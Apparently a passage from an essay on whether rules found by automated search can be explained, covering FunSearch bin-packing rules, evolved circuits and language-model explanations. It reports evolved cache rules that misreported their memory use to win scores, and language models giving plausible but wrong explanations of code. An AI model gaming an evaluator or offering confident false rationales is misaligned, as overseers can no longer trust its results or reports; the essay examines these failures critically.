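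Thompson and Layzell never found out what stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out several possibilities, including the circuit's own heat, and guessed that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges. Without an answer, nobody could predict how well the circuit would work on another chip or after the chip had aged.

For critical uses, Thompson and Layzell suggested embedding such circuits in a simpler error-recovering framework, which engineers might be able to verify formally. The framework could reset the circuit to a safe starting state if it detected a failure. The bath's mechanical cut-off works similarly. They added that such a framework is easier to build when engineers know more about how the circuit can fail, so even a partial explanation helps. For the tone detector, a monitor could watch for an output that is still changing more than 200 nanoseconds after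 a pulse ends. However, resetting the circuit would not help if the chip were too hot.

### Two searched rules for packing bins

Programs written by language models should be easier to explain than a circuit like this, because people can read them. FunSearch's developers said that its programs tend to be interpretable. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) tested this claim on two rules that FunSearch found.

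In the problem they studied, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each item in a bin before seeing the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule called BestFit puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

FunSearch found the rule c12 for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units, with every size equally likely. The rule is a list of 11 cases, which depend on how much space a bin would have left after receiving the item. Herrmann and Pallez could work out its behaviour from the code:

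1. If a bin would have 7 units or less left, c12 chooses one with a very tight fit.
2. Otherwise, it takes the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, which may be a new one.

The rule therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units. Since the smallest item is 20 units, almost any gap in that range would stay empty permanently. With 500 items, c12 beat BestFit by about 2% on average.

Six of the 11 cases keep c12 from leaving these gaps, but an engineer who deleted them one at a time would see little change. Deleting any one of the first five has no effect, because the next case still gives the bin a score too low to win. Deleting just the sixth allows only one of these gap sizes, 21 units. Herrmann and Pallez point out that the first five can all be deleted together, since the sixth then covers the whole range. After that, deleting the sixth would allow all of these gaps.

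The explanation also predicts that c12 will do worse than BestFit when there are few items, because keeping bins open helps only if enough items arrive later to fill them. Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 does do worse, on average, with fewer than 90 items.

The other rule, c14, was much harder to explain. FunSearch found it for bins of 100 units and a distribution of sizes in which only about 8% of items are smaller than 20. For an item of size *s*, a bin with *b* units free and a capacity of *c*, the rule first calculates

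(*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³

The code makes each bin's score negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. It then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez could follow the code up to this subtraction but had to rely on experiments beyond that.

They compared c14's choices, item by item, with those of WorstFit, a rule that picks the emptiest bin already in use. When both rules reused a bin, they usually picked the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when an old one had room. It did this mostly when the item would have left less than about 20 units in the old bin, so in effect c14 also avoids gaps that are hard to fill.

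The threshold of about 21 units appears nowhere in the code. Finding it took expertise in scheduling and several rounds of experiments, and Herrmann and Pallez describe only the successful ones. They conclude that they had to study c14 just as they would a black box. Their summary of its behaviour is approximate, because c14 sometimes departs from it.

They had adopted a definition under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. This is close to the test for reconstructed reasons, and it distinguishes reading a rule from understanding it. Anyone who knows Python can calculate what c14 will do with a given item, but that doesn't show why the rule beats BestFit or when it will stop doing so.

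### Rewriting a rule with meaningful numbers

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote simpler rules based on the same principle, with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

1. If a bin would have at most *a* units left, choose the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider the bins that would have at least about *b* units left, and choose among them with a standard rule such as taking the first.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

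With suitable values, these rules did slightly better than the searched ones:

| Item sizes | Best *a* and *b* | Average gain over the searched rule | Average gain over BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100, equally likely | 5 and 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Few items below 20 | 1 and 21 | 0.12% (c14) | 3.39% |

Herrmann and Pallez chose *a* and *b* by trying many pairs, so these numbers also came from a search, which may partly explain the tiny lead over c14. But an engineer knows what each number does and can adjust it when the item sizes change. On every distribution Herrmann and Pallez tried, the best simple rule, with its numbers adjusted, beat all the rules found by search. On one distribution, c14 did so badly that its results did not fit on the chart.

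The simple rules also have a weakness that an engineer can calculate in advance. Suppose all the items are tiny, the bins hold 100 units and *b* is 21. The rule stops filling each bin at about 79 units, so it uses up to 100/79 ≈ 1.27 times as many bins as necessary. A safety case for a system that might run out of bins could therefore include the smallest expected item size as an assumption.

A rewrite like this fully explains the new rule, but it explains the old one only as far as the two behave alike. For c12 the match is close, since a smoothed version used the same number of bins in 68.8% of trials and never differed by more than one. The match for c14 is looser, so a company that wanted to rely on the explanation would do better to install the simple rule instead of c14.

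The search was still useful because it showed that it was possible to beat BestFit on these items. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing this may have helped them find their own rules.

### When the score rose for the wrong reason

Anyone explaining a program's success also has to rule out faults in the scoring. *Vulcan* (2025) reports a search that produced 50 rules for managing a cache. The evaluator scored the evolved rules 3% to 5.1% better than simply removing the oldest object. Each rule also had to report how much memory it used for its own records. The researchers read the code and found that all 50 rules had reported too little. The rules were exceeding their memory budget, while the standard rules they were compared with stayed within it.

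An engineer who had not noticed that the memory figures were false could have written a convincing account of why the winning rule keeps the right objects. If that account is right, most of the gain will remain once somebody corrects the figures. If the gain disappears, it came from the extra memory. Neither the list of edits nor the scores would have prompted anyone to run this test, because the evaluator accepted the false figures every time.

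### Explanations written by language models

Many search systems already have a language model put ideas into words during the search. *ATLAS* (2026) describes several. EoH stores each program with a short description of its main idea, and ReEvo writes critiques about why one program beats another. Another method writes the description after the code to reduce mismatches between them. A description that matches the code is an improvement, but it may still give the wrong reason for the score.

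HeurEvo, a system for problems such as planning delivery routes, comes closer to recording a rationale. One language model first writes a plan that gives each step a goal and a time limit, and another then writes the code (Wu, Barbalho and colleagues, 2026, *HeurEvo*). In one plan for finding a short tour of many cities, the third step has 32 seconds to escape from tours that small changes cannot improve. An AI agent called the Interpreter compares each new program with its parent, using the code changes, the results and a record of what each step did.

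These goals are easy to test. If the third step never shortens a tour after the second step has finished, it is not doing its stated job. But Wu and colleagues judge HeurEvo by its solutions, which took two minutes to compute and were on average 1.45% better on new problems than those a commercial solver found in 48 hours. The researchers do not measure how often the Interpreter's explanations are right.

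In *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025), genetic programming evolves formulas for scheduling factory jobs, and ChatGPT then describes them in ordinary language. Xu, Liu and Ong planned to assess whether the descriptions were clear, useful and faithful to the formulas, but they report no measure of accuracy. At least one description in their printed example is wrong. ChatGPT wrote that a formula uses transport times and "slack", the spare time before a job is due. The formula includes transport time but neither slack nor a due date, so moving a job's deadline cannot change the formula's result. Another formula multiplies one of its terms by a queue's length minus that same length, which is always zero, and ChatGPT's description does not mention this.

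ChatGPT used its analysis of old formulas to write new ones as a starting point for the search. The search still produced significantly better rules than ordinary genetic programming in three of six single-goal tests, with no significant difference in the other three. A language model can therefore suggest good new formulas even when it misdescribes an old one, so better scores are poor evidence that an explanation is accurate.

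ResearchEVO goes furthest, turning the winning program into a complete research paper. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) call the principle behind its writing stage "post-hoc rationalization". A language model grades the drafts, and the system checks that every cited work exists in its database. This check prevents invented references, but a wrong explanation can still cite real work.

An experiment supported one of the system's explanations. The search had found a new way to train neural networks that solve physical equations. Training balances several goals, and the new method caps the change in each goal's weight at 10% per step. According to the generated paper, this cap keeps training stable. If so, removing it should make the network's updates larger and its solutions worse. Removing it had both effects.

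A second generated paper is less convincing. It concerns a decoder, a program that works out which errors have probably occurred in a quantum computer. The decoder gives every possible error a weight and looks for the combination of errors that fits the measurements with the lowest total weight, so more likely errors normally get lower weights. The search multiplied some weights by constants between 1.2 and 1.5, which reduced the decoder's failure rate by about 0.9% on average.

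The generated paper attributes these constants to a calibration that varied each one on a validation set, but Zhao and colleagues report that the evolutionary search found them. The paper's physical explanation for one constant, 1.2, is that the affected errors are exposed to correlated measurement faults. That seems to predict a change in the wrong direction, because extra faults should make these errors more likely and their weights lower, while multiplying by 1.2 makes the weights higher. There may be a subtler reason why the constant helps.

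For large neural networks, even specialists have moved away from seeking a full explanation. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into understandable components and describing how these work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these tools for monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

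### Testing a reason for part C

Suppose the developers of the physiotherapy bath ask a language model about part C, which heats the water in short bursts while the sensor's reading stays exactly the same. The model answers that part C checks the sensor by warming the water briefly to see whether the reading changes. The explanation is plausible, since a reading that never changes is a common sign of a stuck sensor, and reassuring, because it would make part C a safety feature.

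If the explanation is right, the program should react when a burst of heat leaves the reading unchanged, for instance by sounding the alarm. The developers can test this by freezing the simulated reading at 40 °C and tracking the water temperature. When they do, the bursts continue, no alarm sounds, and the water can become hot enough to scald. These results contradict the explanation, and a safety case that relied on it would have listed the bursts as a safeguard when they are a hazard.

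The developers might then suggest that part C serves no purpose and survived because it never ran during the search. If so, deleting it will change nothing while the sensor works, and the bath will cool if the sensor sticks while the heater is off. They can check both predictions in an afternoon. If both are correct, they can leave part C out and record why, in case a later search puts it back.
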